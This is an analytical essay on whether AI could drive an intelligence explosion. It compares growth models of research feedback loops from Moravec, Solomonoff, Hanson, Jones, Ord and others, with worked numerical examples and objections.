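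It is unclear whether software amplifies people in the required sense. A chemist with a good search engine finds papers faster, and may get an idea from one of them, but is not obviously better at having ideas. Yudkowsky argued that no software had ever turned an average user into an Engelbart, and that doing so would very probably require rewiring the brain directly. Biological methods might one day achieve that, but tools like Engelbart's had not by 2008, even though they helped people get more done.

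Vinge also described how the loop between software and hardware could fail. He suggested that the maximum effectiveness of a software system might grow only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. A millionfold increase in computing power would then bring only twice the gain of a thousandfold increase, and software could be too weak to support radical research on new hardware. Vinge presented this as a possible obstacle to Moore's law and offered no data for it.

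### Automating AI research piece by piece

A different proposal leaves the researchers as they are and automates their work one task at a time. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, calls the eventual result "comprehensive AI services". Each service is a system that does a particular kind of job, such as translating a text or testing software, and one service would develop new services. Drexler thought this was a more direct path to an intelligence explosion than a single machine that rewrites itself. The whole system of research would improve without any part of it needing to modify itself.

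In his main argument, he assumes that advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up all human tasks. The tasks in AI research that machines cannot yet do are human tasks, so he concludes that advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up all of AI research. The conclusion follows, but a defender of premise 2 can reject the assumption. Perhaps machines will take over coding and testing bit by bit but will not be able to come up with ideas until they can do everything a researcher can.

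Drexler's examples show that by 2017 programs could already search for good values of the settings that engineers choose before training a neural network. Other programs had found better network designs and better rules for adjusting a network during training. In each case, people still had to define the space of possibilities the program searched. Drexler expected new search spaces, and fundamental innovations generally, to depend on human insight "for some time to come". He argued that even narrow automation could greatly speed up implementing and testing people's ideas.

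He gives a clearer case in a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*. Training a neural network requires calculating how a small change in each of the network's adjustable numbers would affect its error. Researchers used to work out the formulas by hand and then program them for each family of models, which was slow and error-prone. Then software such as Theano automated the mathematics. In Drexler's view, this turned neural networks from a specialised practice into something that many more people could work on, and together with large datasets and graphics chips it set off the deep-learning revolution. Researchers still had to come up with new networks themselves, but they could now try one without first doing pages of calculus. Drexler cautions in the same essay that relieving a single bottleneck brings only incremental change, and that a revolution would require breaking all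 of them.

The main objection to Drexler's picture is that many complex tasks cannot be split into separate jobs. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) gave the example of writing his own critique. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind nearly all the time, update it as he wrote, and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He could not see how one service could understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that wrote the critique. People also use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks, so he thought it would probably be more efficient to build those faculties into one system than to rebuild them for every service.

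Language models have since confirmed part of this objection. Four years after his report, Drexler wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, but a single general technology now provided translation, summaries, code and medical answers. One complaint in the online discussion *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* was that GPT-4 was more unified than a reader of Drexler would have expected. Drexler still thought his abstract model fitted well, because developers adapt the general models to particular tasks. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he adds that systems made of many components have become dominant. Both observations seem right, since a developer can build a system from many components and use the same general model in most of them.

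The outcome of this dispute matters little for premise 2, because Ngo was broadly sympathetic to the claim that AI services would be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. His objection does matter when it comes to generating ideas. If a good research idea requires someone to hold a whole problem in mind, that work may be among the last to be automated piece by piece, and its speed would still depend on people.

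### Growth without an abrupt break

Vinding questions the turning point in the usual story of an intelligence explosion, when machines take over the design of machines. He argues that people have never designed machines by ingenuity alone, but have always worked with the best tools available. Computers already contribute calculations and illustrations that no human could produce. By that standard, superhuman abilities have long been helping to build more superhuman abilities, and the result has been continued growth but hardly an explosion.

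Vinding also doubts that human software engineers are the main bottleneck. Even if they were, and a million times as many agents began writing better software, shortages of hardware and energy would soon slow the work. People and machines would have to expand the whole economy to overcome those shortages, so he thinks an intelligence explosion depends on whether the economy can grow explosively.

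This contradicts the strict reading of premise 2, because tools have been contributing all along, but it also gives a reason to doubt that their contribution will ever lead to runaway improvement. The second point is weaker. Naam's evidence is that growth at Google and Intel slowed as the companies got bigger, and for Google he means growth in revenue, employees and servers. Those figures measure the size of a business, and a company can grow more slowly while its engineers get faster at designing chips. More importantly, people supplied most of the ideas throughout the period Vinding describes, so the record is much better evidence of what happens when tools improve around human inventors than of what would happen if the tools began to do the inventing.

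### Saving labour and supplying ideas

A tool that can't generate ideas can still speed up research. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, and each idea takes her one hour to think up and three hours to program and test. She gets through ten ideas a week. If better software halves the programming and testing time, each idea takes two and a half hours and she gets through sixteen. Even if programming and testing took no time at all, she could not get through more than forty, because she would still spend an hour thinking up each idea.

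The calculation assumes that she can turn spare hours into ideas. If she has ten ideas a week however busy she is, the software gives her more free time but no more ideas. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about something close to this, and the truth is probably somewhere in between. Even if she has no more ideas than before, she learns sooner which of her ten work and can use that knowledge to choose the next ten.

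AI systems can save labour in this way too. One comment in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes the company's work up to the second quarter of 2026, is that "humans have ideas" and the models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times as fast as before. The company thinks people are better, for now, at research taste, such as choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. It argues that progress would compound even if that never changed, because each researcher would direct far more work.

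When a tool supplies ideas, the researcher's thinking time no longer limits how fast research can go. Drexler's search programs already supply ideas to a small extent. A person decides which kinds of network design to consider, and the program finds a particular design that nobody had thought of and that works better than the existing ones. The program has generated a useful idea, even though a person chose where to look. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and tests new algorithms, searches a much larger space of possibilities. A laboratory that wants more designs within the space people have chosen can run the program on more computers.

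## The singularity as the point where computing produces ideas

A laboratory that gets more designs by running a program on more computers is already buying ideas with computing. If the singularity is the point where computing can stand in for human idea generation, it matters how much of that work computing has to do. People who say that the two will become equivalent could mean any of these things:

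- Computing can buy some ideas at some price.
- A unit of research costs less in computing than in salaries.
- Computing can replace people in every research task, so research effort grows with the amount of computing.

Suppose a mathematician could find a certain algorithm for $50,000 of salary, while a search program needs $1 million of computing to find it. The laboratory can buy the idea with computing, but it would be foolish to buy many at that price. If computing becomes cheap enough that the search costs $5,000, the laboratory will give every problem of that kind to the computers. Its staff still choose the problems and judge the results, so once that work fills their week, adding computers produces no more research. If computers fully replace the staff, they can do the choosing and judging too, so doubling the number of computers can double the number of projects.

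Whether computers can fully replace researchers is separate from whether they are good value for money. They might be able to do everything a researcher does and still cost far more. In that case, they would add little to research at first but contribute more as computing got cheaper.

Suppose people working without help from computers would double computer speed every two years. The researcher in the earlier example, who spent an hour thinking up each idea, could get through at most four times as many ideas, however good her software was. If all research on computers had the same limit, speed would double every six months at best, which is much faster but still steady exponential growth. A looser bottleneck might allow more, depending on how easily computing can make up for scarce labour. The classic models of the singularity have no such bottleneck, because they treat computers and people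 as interchangeable sources of research.

### Moravec's equations

The simplest of these models is in Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). In it, *W* is the world's knowledge and *V* is the speed of computers. Moravec assumed that each fixed addition to knowledge multiplies speed by a fixed amount, so *V* = exp(*W*), or *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *W*. He chose units that make all the other constants disappear. He then tried three cases, which differ in who adds to *W*.

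If a constant number of people work unassisted at a steady pace, knowledge grows at a steady rate, or d*W*/d*t* = 1. Then *W* = *t* and *V* = exp(*t*), which is an ordinary Moore's law.

If computers do all the work, knowledge (*W*) grows in proportion to their speed (*V*), so d*W*/d*t* = *V*. Because *V* = exp(*W*), d*V*/d*t* = *V* × d*W*/d*t* = *V*². The solution is *V* = −1/*t*, where *t* is negative and rises towards zero. Speed is 1/8 at *t* = −8, 1/4 at −4, 1/2 at −2 and 1 at −1. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings occur before *t* = 0, and speed goes to infinity as *t* approaches zero.

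Moravec thought it most realistic that people keep working at a steady pace while computers gradually overtake them. Then d*W*/d*t* = 1 + *V*, so d*V*/d*t* = *V*(1 + *V*). Dividing by *V*(1 + *V*) and integrating gives ln(*V*/(1 + *V*)) = *t*, which rearranges to *V* = 1/(exp(−*t*) − 1). When *V* is very small, this solution is almost the same as the curve for people alone. This solution also reaches infinity at *t* = 0.

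If people alone would double computer speed every two years, one unit of Moravec's time is 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 years. The mixed case then runs as follows, where *V* is also the ratio of the computers' research contribution to the people's.

| *V* | Years until the curve reaches infinity | Doubling time at the current pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13.3 | 24 months |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 22 months |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 16 months |
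| 1 | 2.0 | 12 months |
| 10 | 0.3 | 2 months |

Computers go from contributing a tenth as much as people to contributing equally in about 4.9 years, and the curve reaches infinity two years later. People alone would have needed 6.6 years for the same tenfold rise in speed, so computers save about 1.7 years before they match people.

The mixed model has no threshold. Even at *V* = 0.01, research is 1 percent faster than it would be without computers, and the curve has no kink at *V* = 1. But someone living through the early years could reasonably believe that computers were adding nothing. *V* takes 6.4 years to rise from 0.01 to 0.1 instead of 6.6, and that difference of about three months could easily get lost in a noisy record of chip speeds.

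Moravec's model does not refute premise 2 of the chicken-and-egg argument, because he assumed there was no threshold when he wrote 1 + *V*. He could just as easily have written a model in which computers contribute nothing until *V* reaches 1. People would then need the full 6.6 years to raise *V* from 0.1 to 1, after which the curve is the same as before and reaches infinity two years later. The strong conclusion is true in this modified model, but the threshold delays everything by only 1.7 years. The delay is short because the people in the model were already making computers exponentially faster without help. If they were making no progress on their own, a threshold could cause an indefinite delay.

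### Weaker links between knowledge and speed

Moravec wrote that *V* = exp(*W*) "is surely too optimistic". He had been thinking of independent innovations, whose effects multiply. A better sorting algorithm might halve the computation needed, a better processor design might double the computation from the same number of gates, and a better type of circuit might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together, these would make computing eight times as effective. But a lot of new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching a growing store of knowledge may take more and more computing.

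He therefore tried weaker assumptions, and most of them still produced a singularity. It remains if *V* is exp(√*W*), or even the exponential of the fourth root of *W*. It disappears if *V* = *W*, which gives ordinary exponential growth, but to his surprise it returns if *V* = *W*². That could happen if the number of computers and the power of each one both grow in proportion to knowledge. If people also keep contributing, the solution in this case is *W* = tan(*t*), which first reaches infinity at *t* = π/2.

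In 1999, Moravec could not solve the cases between *V* = *W* and *V* = *W*². Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, handled them with a single quantity *x* that grows at a rate of *x* to the power *p*. If *p* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If *p* is even slightly greater than 1, *x* reaches infinity at a finite time, and bringing *p* closer to 1 only postpones it. Starting from *x* = 1, this happens at *t* = 1 when *p* = 2, at *t* = 10 when *p* = 1.1, and at *t* = 100 when *p* = 1.01.

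The distant singularities are less meaningful than they look. With a power of 1.01, halfway to the date when *x* becomes infinite, it has already grown by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Any physical limit on computing would probably have changed the equation long before then.

Some growth rates fall between a power of 1 and any higher power. If *x* grows at the rate *x*(1 + log *x*), it follows a double exponential, exp(exp(*t*) − 1), which rises extremely fast but is finite at every time *t*. If the bracket is squared, the singularity returns, at *t* = 1. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured something like the double exponential. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil found a power greater than 1 hard to justify in theory, but thought he could justify a logarithmic factor. His example was the Internet, whose value to each user he believed grows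 only with the logarithm of the number of users.

Nobody can choose between these curves by mathematics alone. For AI software, growth speeds up if the returns parameter is above 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates this parameter at between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, so growth may or may not speed up.

### Halving intervals

A well-known version of Moravec's case of computers alone uses no equations. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Whose fault are the infinities?*, asked what would happen to a two-year doubling time for computer speed once AIs running on the computers did the research. The doublings would take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, so infinitely many would fit into four years. Yudkowsky had published the argument in early 1996, in *Staring into the Singularity*, and asked whether he was the first to suggest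 that the process might actually reach infinity.

The intervals add up to four years because the researchers get their faster computers only at the end of each doubling. In Moravec's equations, the researchers speed up continuously, and computers alone take about 2.9 years to get from *V* = 1 to infinity.

Yudkowsky returned to the same equation in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), to distinguish engineers who use computers from engineers who run on them. He imagined chip designers who were themselves software, running on the chips they designed. Given chips from six doublings in the future, they would work 64 times as fast. Yudkowsky, who had no inside knowledge of Intel, guessed that computers from ten years in the future might let its human engineers reach the next doubling in 17 months instead of 18. One reader objected that Intel could not simulate its current designs on ten-year-old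 machines. Even if Yudkowsky underestimated the benefit, faster computers help human engineers with only some of their tasks, while they speed up everything done by engineers who are software.

Yudkowsky did not find the software engineers "the tiniest bit realistic". He also thought the example avoided the interesting part of the problem, because its researchers get faster but never smarter. Moravec's equations have the same limitation.

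The argument from halving intervals also has a practical gap. Replying to Yudkowsky's question in *Re: Whose fault are the infinities?*, Ken Clements (1999) pointed out that the amount of computing a given sum of money will buy doubles, but a computer already in use stays the same speed. Somebody therefore has to keep buying new machines, and a model of the feedback loop should include that spending.

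### Solomonoff's model

Eleven years before Yudkowsky's essay, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff had published a model that included the spending and reaches infinity at a finite date. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) uses *c* for the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, and *x* for the amount of computing that a dollar buys. Both start at 1.

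Spending money at a rate *R* adds machine researchers to the community, so d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*. The community makes computing cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to its size, so d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*. Solomonoff set *A* at about 0.173, which makes computing per dollar double every four years if the community stays at its original size. A community twice as large would do it in two years. Combining the equations gives

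d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*.

The *c*² term eventually dominates, as the *V*² term does in Moravec's model, and the community reaches infinite size at a finite date for any positive *R*. If *R* = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and the curve reaches infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. Spending a hundred times less makes the wait less than five times as long, because the money buys more and more computing as time passes.

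Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, roughly enough to match the computer scientists of the day, would have cost $100 billion. At the 1985 rate of progress, their total price would fall to $100 million in about forty years. If people then spent $10 million a year on the machines, what he called the "infinity point" would be 11 years away.

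He did not take infinity literally, since infinities in science usually indicate that the equations stop being valid before that point. He still expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He thought the critical assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. Until then, the fall had depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He thought several new technologies already in sight could lower the cost by several more orders of magnitude. Further progress would need technologies that nobody had discovered yet, and he admitted that for this he had only faith based on past performance. Sandberg similarly argues that an infinity does not discredit a growth model. Newton's theory of gravity also has infinities, and they only mark the limits of where it applies. A better test is how well the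 model fits growth before the infinity.

Of the early models, Solomonoff's is the closest to the chicken-and-egg argument. His equations start after people have built a machine with near-human problem-solving ability, and they leave out anything weaker machines might contribute before then. But he also forecast an earlier milestone, a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, and expected it a few years before the near-human machine. So he doesn't seem to have thought that a machine must match human ability before it can help improve itself.

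### Hanson's hired computers

Hanson's 1998 model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* shows how a fall in the price of computing can affect the whole economy without any feedback into research. Hanson assumes that computers can either complement human workers, as office machines do, or take over their jobs. While computing is expensive, nobody builds machine workers, because the same hardware earns more doing ordinary computing. As the price falls, machine workers become worthwhile, and investors keep building them until both uses of the hardware are equally profitable.

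In the simplest version, the switch happens for all jobs at once. Hanson thought this unrealistic, and in a later version he gave people a different advantage over computers in each type of job. As computers get cheaper, they take the jobs one by one, and there is "no special date when machine intelligence is 'invented'". In premise 2, by contrast, the arrival of a particular machine changes everything.

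In Hanson's model, with numbers he considered conservative, the world economy grows by 4.3 percent a year before machine workers and 45 percent a year afterwards, so it doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If jobs that only people can do keep a fifth of labour's original importance in production, the economy still doubles every 27 months. But growth then stays at the new rate, because Hanson assumed that technology improves at a rate fixed from outside the model. The extra workers produce more goods without making technology advance any faster. Even full replacement of people in ordinary jobs therefore doesn't produce the classic curve unless computers also do the research that improves computers.

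Hanson briefly tried a version in which technology improves with experience of production. In that version, moving less than 4 percent of labour's role from people to computers cuts the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. Moving slightly more makes steady growth impossible, and growth keeps accelerating. He set this version aside to keep his estimates conservative. The model is too sensitive to small changes to be a good guide to dates, but it shows that acceleration can begin when machines do only a small part of human work, if the economy is already close to the point where growth becomes self-reinforcing.

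In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes Hanson's model as an economy where people can freely convert computers into skilled labour. He objects that the model includes no agent smarter than existing people, and so doesn't address whether such an agent could invent still smarter ones. He is right about this gap, but a model without smarter agents is enough to test whether faster research must wait for them.

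### The argument on the Extropians list

Moravec's equations drew criticism in late 1999 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical future technology. In *Re: Hans Moravec*, the programmer Hal Finney (1999) objected to the version with *V* = *W*². He doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because diminishing returns would set in. He also expected "friction" losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. Finney had recently shown the list some similar equations of his own.

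Two days later, Billy Brown (1999), in *RE: Hans Moravec*, answered that diminishing returns would not come "anytime soon". He compared making faster computers to making more efficient factories, which engineers can do in many ways, and contrasted both with making faster aeroplanes. He also thought that automation was reducing friction by replacing inefficient dealings between people with efficient ones between programs. His reply answers the point about coordination better than the one about returns. He argued mainly that hard physical limits were far away, but improvements can become harder to find long before anyone reaches those limits.

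The next day, in his own message headed *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hanson (1999) made the broader complaint that such exercises in effect "try to reinvent fifty years of economic research" on growth. He thought anyone could write down equations, with or without singularities, and that the best guide to the effects of computers was the set of equations that had best explained economic growth so far.

He also offered a test in which the growth of output depends on several factors multiplied together, such as capital, technology and population, each raised to some power below 1. Increasing any one factor alone brings diminishing returns, but if the powers add up to more than 1, increasing all the factors together brings increasing returns. Hanson asked whether the change that computers bring is enough to shift growth from diminishing to increasing returns.

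For example, suppose output depends on three factors, each raised to the power 0.4. If capital and technology grow in line with output but the number of workers is fixed, the powers of the growing factors add up to 0.8. Doubling output then raises the speed at which it grows by only 74 percent, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. If computers can fully replace the workers, labour can grow with output too, and the total becomes 1.2. Doubling output then raises its speed of growth by 130 percent, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. A singularity is therefore possible even with diminishing returns to each factor on its own, and Finney's objection is not decisive by itself.

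Hanson advises learning from past growth. That record can help economists estimate the exponents in an equation like his, but it contains little information about how much of a researcher's work a computer could take over, because it comes from economies where nobody could manufacture researchers.

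## When a research feedback loop sustains itself

The growth economics that Hanson recommended to the Extropians now supplies the standard equation for AI research that feeds on itself. The economist Charles Jones published it in 1995 to explain where new technology comes from:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, δ is their productivity, and ^ means "to the power". λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work or losing time coordinating. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make only about 1.5 times as much progress. β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find as people use up the easy ones. If β is 0.4, each time the level of technology doubles, the percentage growth rate from the same number of researchers falls by about a quarter.

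This is already a feedback loop, because the level of technology affects how fast technology improves. But with a fixed number of researchers, technology improves by a smaller and smaller percentage each year. In Jones's explanation of the real economy's steady growth, better technology supported a growing population, which supplied more researchers. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, technology grows 1.5 times as fast as the research workforce.

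### Putting AI labour into the equation

Toby Ord of Oxford University, who wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows what happens if AI replaces the people in Jones's equation. He lets *A* stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling *A* allows the same computers to run twice as many AI researchers. The amount of labour is then *A* multiplied by the amount of computing. If the amount of computing stays fixed, the equation becomes

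d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*, where *r* = 1 + λ − β

and *k* is a constant. This *r* is the returns parameter. It is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, which means that the extra AI researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Each doubling takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the last. Here are two cases with λ at 0.6, where the first doubling takes a year:

| | β = 0.4, so *r* = 1.2 | β = 0.8, so *r* = 0.8 |
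|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | 1.15 times |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 3.5 years |
| First ten doublings together | 5.8 years | 20.2 years |
| Time until the curve reaches infinity | 7.7 years | never |

After ten doublings, both loops have 1,024 times as many AI researchers, but because some work is duplicated, they do only 64 times as much useful work. In the left-hand case, ideas are 16 times as hard to find, so the percentage growth rate has quadrupled. In the right-hand case, they are 256 times as hard to find, so the growth rate has fallen to a quarter. Although the right-hand loop has no people in it, it does not produce runaway growth. *A* still keeps rising, roughly as the fifth power of time.

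As in Moravec's equations, the AI researchers never get cleverer. They match people at research from the start and only become more numerous. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a labour explosion. He sees it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### How much harder ideas have become

Economists have good evidence that β is above zero. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) studied a range of industries, products and firms, and found research effort rising and research productivity falling in all of them. In their best-known example, Moore's law, doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers by the end of their data as in the early 1970s. In the 2017 working-paper version, they explain that exponential growth continued because large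 increases in research effort made up for the falling productivity.

Whether a feedback loop sustains itself also depends on how much progress the extra research produces. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times, or once every two years. The 18-fold increase in research effort was a little more than four doublings, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. If the researchers had been programs that doubled in number with every doubling of density, they would have multiplied much faster than the work got harder. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find without *r* falling below 1, though the calculation doesn't show that chip research could have sustained such a loop, because it ignores the factories and capital that chip-making also needs.

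The ratio in this calculation is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. It is useful because people can estimate it before any AI researcher exists. I will call it the research return only in the economists' sense, in which it equals λ/β under steady growth in Jones's model.

 It is 1.5 in the left-hand case above and 0.75 in the right-hand case, and it passes 1 at the same point as *r*.

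### Estimates for AI software

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate this return for AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They count how many times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. They also call this number *r*, but it differs from the exponent in Ord's equation except at the tipping point, which is 1 for both.

One illustration of the tipping point starts with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same computers can then run two AI researchers, and each further doubling doubles that number again. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes more papers than the last. If the second takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the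 doublings last 2, 1.5 and just over 1 month, and efficiency would reach infinity after eight months if the pattern continued.

They estimate the actual number by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Most of the figures come from the research group Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of the return |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
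| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these, and its range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. Even that estimate uses the number of researchers in the field as a proxy for research effort, and its data measure how efficiently developers can train a system, not how efficiently they can run it. The figure for algorithms in general is the weakest. It is a typical improvement of 28 percent a year divided by growth of about 7 percent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which may be a poor measure of growth in the number of people improving algorithms. For language models, the systems that matter most here, Eth and Davidson had only a preliminary Epoch analysis,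 which suggested a return at least as high as for image recognition.

They then raise the estimate by up to a factor of two for improvements made after the main training, and by up to another factor of two for new capabilities that efficiency figures miss, which gives a range of about 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power for experiments. These adjustments are mostly judgement, and the tipping point falls well inside the final range.

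Progress could be fast even with a return below 1. If the first doubling after full automation took a month and the return were 0.7, each doubling would take 35 percent longer than the last, but software would improve about 30-fold in under a year. With a return of 3, the next three doublings would take 19 days, 12 days and about a week. The return must eventually fall to zero as software approaches physical limits, but Eth and Davidson see no good reason to think those limits lie just above human ability.

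### Acceleration without an explosion

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes self-sustaining acceleration from an "intelligence explosion." Acceleration is self-sustaining if the percentage growth rate rises as the technology improves, with outside inputs held fixed. In an intelligence explosion, capabilities go to infinity in a finite time. The paper adds that automating research guarantees neither, since diminishing returns could prevent the explosion that Good expected.

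Their basic model has two loops. In Jones's original loop, better algorithms directly affect how hard it is to find further improvements. In the other, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. Each link in a loop has a strength, or elasticity, which is the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1 percent. Multiplying the strengths along each loop and adding the two results gives the total feedback. Acceleration sustains itself if the total is above 1.

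When people and AI do research together and their labour is interchangeable, the strength of the loop through AI is λ multiplied by AI's share of the work. If β is 0.4, Jones's loop has a strength of 0.6. If λ is also 0.6, the two loops add up to more than 1 once AI does over two-thirds of the work, so the feedback can sustain itself before AI replaces every human researcher. If β is 0.8 instead, the loops add up to only 0.8 even with no human researchers left.

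Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated where AI research stood in September 2026. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. On these figures, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimated the actual increase at about 9 percent, based on engineers' own reports of how much AI helped them, though they thought those reports were too high. They concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger.

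The margin is less certain than it looks. The 9 percent is an average over models released since February 2025, so the recent effect could be much larger. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, rather than threefold. With that figure and the same growth in inputs, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the loop would already sustain itself.

A feedback loop can pass the threshold and later fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than with others, which could produce temporary "growth spurts". For example, if the low-level code that runs a model uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double the code's efficiency. Progress on that code may be very fast until it reaches this limit, after which any further acceleration has to come from somewhere else.

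### Faster than any exponential, but never infinite

Moravec found that in an equation with *A*^*r*, any *r* above 1 makes the curve reach infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this result comes from the choice of equation and does not hold for feedback loops in general.

He replaces *A*^*r* with any function of *A*, written *f*(*A*), that stays positive. At level *A*, technology needs a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*) to climb a small step d*A*. Adding up these times for every step from the starting level to infinity gives the total time of the climb:

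*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*)

If the total is finite, the curve reaches infinity at that date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. When *f*(*A*) is *A*² and *A* starts at 1, the total is exactly 1. When *f*(*A*) is *A* log *A*, the total grows as log(log *A*), extremely slowly but without limit, so the curve never reaches infinity.

The *A* log *A* case is the double exponential that Kurzweil favoured, which overtakes every ordinary exponential. Starting from 10, and using natural logarithms, *A* passes 500 after one unit of time, 20 million after two and 10²⁰ after three. Ord thinks such an equation could arise if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the research community grew. He admits that in continuous models only a narrow range of equations behaves this way, and that a little more duplication or difficulty could move growth outside that range. The range becomes much wider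 once he accounts for how long each turn of the loop lasts.

### Generation time

In a differential equation, every improvement feeds back at once. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help with its successor. Ord calls the time for one turn of the loop the generation time. He compares it to the delay in feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart. The volume rises in steps, about one every tenth of a second, because sound takes that long to cross the gap.

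Suppose every generation takes six months. The first new system is 10 times as capable as its predecessor, the next 100 times, the next 10,000 times, and so on. After five years there have been ten generations, each of which added a finite amount, so capability is still finite. The same is true after any number of years. However large the improvement per generation, it can't produce a mathematical singularity if the generation time is fixed or has a minimum above zero.

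If the generations take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, infinitely many of them fit into a year. Even if each adds only one unit of capability, the total reaches infinity by the end of that year. Ord proves that a singularity requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up to an infinite one. If the generations take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they keep getting shorter, but their total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity however large the gains are. Yudkowsky's halving intervals and the models of Solomonoff and Moravec reach infinity because their generations get shorter fast enough.

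Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. If each six-month generation brings a bigger multiple than the last, the doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at six months.

Eth and Davidson think the length of training runs might shrink towards zero. If a run takes two months and researchers make training 30 times as efficient, they can use part of the gain to cut the time to a third and the rest to train a system with ten times the effective computing. Repeating this would keep shortening the runs, so Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay a software explosion, not prevent it. Ord doubts that any useful loop can get arbitrarily short. Replacing today's chip-making machines takes decades, improving a model's main training takes months, and rewriting the software around a model may take seconds. But the fastest loops change only a small part of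 the system and probably run out of improvements soon if everything else stays the same. Eth and Davidson's example is a good reason to expect much shorter generations, but it is not much evidence that generation times can approach zero, and Eth and Davidson do not suppose that such improvements could continue forever.

Ord therefore finds it plausible that progress will go through several phases. It starts out exponential, at human speed. AI then takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time, so growth is faster than exponential for a while. When the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much steeper rate, and eventually levels off. Progress remains finite throughout. If each generation doubled capability and took a year at first but only a month at the end, annual growth would rise from a factor of 2 to a factor of 4,096. Ord proposes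 that regulators consider requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

### Thorstad's objection and the replies

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that growth of this kind is unlikely to last. He is attacking the strong claim that the general intelligence of machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. He thinks this claim needs extraordinary evidence because fast growth so often subsides. For example, a well-known 1960 model projected that the world's population would reach infinity by 2026, but by 2019 the United Nations was projecting that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

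Thorstad's other reasons concern what slows growth. Ideas get harder to find. Drug companies won approval for over forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. Some physical limits are close, since the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Intelligence may also grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in performance.

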